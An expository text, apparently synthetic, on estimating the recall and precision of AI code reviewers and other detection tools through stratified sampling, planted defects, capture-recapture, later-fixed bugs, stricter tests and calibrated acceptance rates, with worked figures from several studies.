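Auditors can estimate recall by examining items that the tool did not flag. Suppose a tool flags 500 of 10,000 items and judges confirm 400 of them, so its precision is 80%. Auditors then examine a random 300 of the 9,500 unflagged items and find three defects.

Three in 300 is 1%, so the unflagged items should contain about 95 defects. The tool found 400 of an estimated 495, a recall of 81%. But because this estimate is based on only three defects, the true rate among unflagged items could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%, or about 20 to 275 missed defects. The 95% confidence interval for recall is therefore roughly 59% to 95%.

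Even if the auditors had found no defects, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, so the audit would show only that recall was probably at least 81%.

The width of the interval depends mostly on how many missed defects the auditors find. Examining 3,000 items would turn up about 30 instead of three and narrow the interval to roughly 75% to 86%. Rarer problems require even larger samples. At the Illinois supercomputing centre, about one network alert in 13,000 came from a successful attack, so auditors sampling those alerts at random would need to examine about 39,000 to expect to find three that came from successful attacks.

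Auditors can examine fewer items if they sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose the tool gives every item a suspicion score, and the 500 unflagged items with the highest scores contain 80 of the 95 missed defects, with the remaining 15 spread among the other 9,000. If auditors examine 100 items from the first group and 200 from the second, the standard error of the estimated number of misses is about 32, compared with about 55 for a simple random sample of 300. A simple random sample would need nearly 900 items to match that precision.

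The auditors have to weight the defects they find, because each defect in the first sample stands for five in its group and each defect in the second stands for 45. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-risk group, but the auditors still need to sample it because it contains the defects that the suspicion score missed.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes using this approach, called stratified sampling, to estimate how many prohibited posts a platform misses. A poor risk score makes the audit less efficient but does not bias it, because people still judge a random sample from every group. In a simulation for *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, stratified sampling reduced the spread of the recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of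 Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) also samples the most likely errors more often within each group.

These calculations assume that the auditors make no mistakes. If they notice only 60% of the defects they look at, the three they found imply five in the sample, and recall is 72% instead of 81%. The auditors' false alarms are an even bigger problem when defects are rare. Auditors who wrongly object to 1% of sound items would report about three defects in 300 even if the tool had missed nothing. They can guard against this by confirming each apparent miss with a stronger check, which takes little work because there are few to confirm.

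Auditors also shouldn't know that the tool passed the items they are examining. In the mammogram experiments, when readers could see the software's output, they found fewer of the cancers it had left unmarked. Mixing flagged and unflagged items, with the tool's marks removed, avoids this. In code review, auditors would review whole pull requests from scratch, including some that the tool had commented on, because the tool may have found one bug and missed another.

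### Planted defects

Researchers can plant errors in otherwise sound material and count how many the tool finds, so they don't have to search for rare problems. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) describes a test with 27 planted defects in material for medical papers. A general AI reviewer found 11. Rule-based checks designed for these types of mistake found all 27 and raised no false alarms on clean material.

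The AI reviewer's score depended heavily on which defects the researchers chose to plant. It found five of the six errors in the names of reporting frameworks but only one of the nine breaches of style conventions. Recall on planted defects is a good estimate of recall in normal use only if the planted defects are about as hard to find as real ones. Researchers can also plant only the kinds of error they think of.

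A test also needs material without defects, because a reviewer that objected to everything would find every planted defect. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026), an AI reviewer found nearly all the defects planted in argument diagrams, but it also objected to 11 of 112 correct diagrams.

Someone still has to decide whether a comment refers to a planted defect, which can be unclear if the comment is vague. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) used AI judges for this and tested them by mixing descriptions of six sham defects with those of the planted defects for each document. If a judge decided that a review had reported a sham defect, the judge was wrong. The researchers used the judges' error rates on sham defects to adjust the results, assuming that judges make mistakes equally often with reviewers' own findings.

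### Capture–recapture

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying this method, called capture–recapture, to software inspections. If one reviewer finds *n*₁ defects, another finds *n*₂ and both find *m* of the same ones, the estimated total is:

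*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The earlier estimate that AI reviewers had missed 150 acceptable conference papers used the same reasoning. If one reviewer finds 40 defects, another finds 30, and 20 of those are found by both, the estimated total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. Together the reviewers found 50 different defects, so about 10 remain. If they have no defects in common, the formula divides by zero. A version called Chapman's estimator avoids this by adding one to each of the three counts and subtracting one from the result.

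The basic formula assumes that reviewers work independently and all defects are equally easy to find, so it underestimates the total when some defects are obvious. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes versions of the method that allow for differences between defects, between reviewers, or both. These versions tend to need more reviewers, and *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) gives four as the minimum for suitable estimates.

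AI reviewers can violate the independence assumption badly. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, tested three of them on pull requests where human reviewers had raised 1,912 validated concerns. The AI reviewers found 75, 62 and 25 of these, or 132 different concerns. Independent reviewers would have shared about four concerns, summed over the three pairs, but the published totals imply 33.

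Applying capture–recapture to those overlaps gives an estimate of about 245 concerns, roughly an eighth of the number people raised. Without the human comments, an evaluator would have concluded that the three AI reviewers together found 54% of the concerns, rather than the actual 7%.

Running the same model several times doesn't produce independent reviewers either. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna search 20 codebases for bugs 10 times. On average, 57% of the findings from one run also appeared in another, which would give a capture–recapture estimate of 57% recall. Recall measured against bugs that developers later fixed was 7.6%.

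Using a different model is not enough to solve the problem. In one analysis, other models had an 87% chance of finding a bug that all nine Luna runs had found, but only a 5% chance of finding one that all nine had missed.

### Outcomes that appear later

Long follow-up in breast screening reveals cancers that everyone missed at first, and software researchers can similarly wait for bugs to surface after a review. For their reference standard, Paina and colleagues collected 2,457 bugs that were in the code on 1 January 2025 and that developers fixed in the next 18 months. They had 10 AI models search the original code, which they divided into small sections to help the models find more. The best setup found 20.8% of the bugs. At most 8.1% of a model's findings matched a bug in the reference standard.

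That 8.1% greatly understates precision, because most of the unmatched findings were real bugs that nobody had fixed. The researchers had AI agents try to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input, and the agents confirmed 84% of a sample of unmatched findings, excluding inconclusive cases. A person who graded 180 findings without seeing the agents' verdicts agreed with them on 93% of the 131 that both considered conclusive. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a tool that found exactly the bugs developers would fix over five to ten years would have had a measured precision of only 26% to 47%.

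Later fixes are more useful for measuring recall, but they also depend on what developers notice and care about. A bug that developers never fix is missing from the reference standard, however serious it is. The AI models reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while developers more often fixed code that could not handle some supported kind of input. A manual check of 100 reference bugs also rejected 12 as mistaken.

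Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, compared bugs that human reviewers caught before the merge with bugs that surfaced later. In open-source projects, the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the earlier bugs in its first five comments on each pull request, but only 64.2% of the later ones. A test based only on human review comments would therefore have overstated the AI reviewer's recall for bugs that human reviewers miss.

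Tracing a bug back to the change that caused it is hard. Researchers usually look for the change that last touched the lines a fix altered, but that change may only have reorganised the code. For the study, an AI model checked 1,168 such links between bugs and earlier changes and kept 736. The researchers inspected 40 bugs from the finished benchmark and considered 37 valid.

*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) also worked backwards from known fixes. It tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. The reviewers found 18% to 33% of the defects, and 3% to 5% of their comments identified a known defect. The second figure is not a good measure of precision, because a correct comment about any other bug counts against the reviewer. An AI judge considered 48% to 84% of the comments useful.

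The second version, CR-Bench-v2, drops that measure but keeps usefulness and the share of known defects found. The judges considered 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist useful, but it found only 8.1% of the known defects, while the best systems found about a third. If developers accepted the comments judged useful, Gemini Code Assist would have a high acceptance rate despite missing most of the known defects.

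### Issues that people had already identified

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI measured recall on known bugs in the company's own code. They took bugs that an earlier AI reviewer had flagged and people had verified, and tested how many a newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs even with little computation, and extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. With less computation, recall fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

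The paper acknowledges that the test covers only issues humans had already identified, so it can't show whether the reviewer's new findings are correct. The test also can't reveal issues that both generations of reviewer miss, because the earlier one had to notice an issue for it to be included. The developers who wrote the pull requests had confirmed the serious issues, so acceptance partly determined the reference standard.

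Acceptance also influenced the reference standard in Yang, He and Zhou's study of instruction files, which tell AI coding agents how to behave in a project. Two people examined each of 1,987 comments that raised a concern about these files, considering whether the author later changed the text, what people said in the discussion and whether the claim was true. They rejected 25, leaving 1,962 validated concerns. The researchers could use 1,912 of these in the test, and the three AI reviewers found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them.

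The missed concerns don't seem to have been trivial, since authors acted on 71% of those that all three AI reviewers missed, compared with 55% of those that the AI reviewers found. The low percentages show that AI reviewers raise different concerns from people. But many of the concerns were about what a file should include or whether a rule should exist, so the percentages are a poor guide to how many bugs AI reviewers find in ordinary code.

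### Tests as the reference standard

Tests remove the need for people to judge each case, but someone has to decide what the tests should check. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 AI-written patches for Django, a tool for building websites. All had passed a benchmark's original tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, based on stricter tests and a later check of the labels.

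Each model reviewed every patch at three levels of effort. Depending on the model and level, the reviewers accepted 45% to 78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6% to 20% of the correct ones. The best setting, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, rejected 30 wrong patches and two correct ones, so 94% of its rejections were right. But wrong patches were unusually common in this sample. The researchers calculated that close to one in six Django patches that pass the original tests is wrong. If one in six were wrong here, about 66% of rejections would be right at the same error rates, and recall would still be 55%.

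The stricter tests may have been too strict. An AI model that compared the tests with the original problem descriptions judged that 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong had failed on requirements missing from the description. Some of the reviewers' apparent mistakes may therefore have been reasonable approvals. OpenAI describes the same problem in other coding benchmarks, where tests that developers wrote to check one specific change can reject other valid solutions.

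### Calibrating acceptance with known cases

Developers can keep using acceptance rates if they measure how practitioners respond to cases with known answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did half of this for code patches in March 2026. The acceptance equation applies in the same way if each patch is treated as a finding and a decision to merge as acceptance.

METR had four maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without telling them which were which. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches. METR therefore divided the AI models' merge rates by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. Even after this adjustment, it concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that had passed the benchmark's tests.

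The 68% is an estimate of *s*. Dividing the merge rate by it gives the true share of good patches only if *f* is zero, that is, if maintainers never accept a bad patch. With a merge rate of 34% and an *s* of 0.68, the share of good patches is 50% if *f* is zero, 41% if *f* is 0.1 and 29% if *f* is 0.2. To estimate *f*, METR would have had to include patches that it knew were bad.

*s* is also uncertain because it is estimated from only 47 human-written patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted 50% could be from 43% to 63% even if *f* is zero. METR's published intervals do not include this uncertainty. The method also assumes that maintainers treat good AI-written patches the same as good human-written ones, which may not be true if the AI's style makes maintainers more suspicious.

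To calibrate the acceptance rate of a code reviewer, a developer could mix known correct findings, each backed by a failing test, and plausible false ones into its normal output. The shares of correct and false findings that engineers accept would estimate *s* and *f*, respectively, which the developer could use to convert the overall acceptance rate into precision. Before releasing the code to users, the developer would have to undo any change that an engineer made because of a planted false finding. Hospitals could use past scans instead, so that no patient's care depended on the answers.

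Planted false findings have to be as convincing as the tool's real mistakes. A comment that reverses an obvious fact is easy to make but may be easy to reject, which would make *f* look too low and precision too high. Findings judged wrong in earlier blinded checks are a better source, and developers should replace them after each major update to the tool, because the new version may make mistakes that are harder to recognise.
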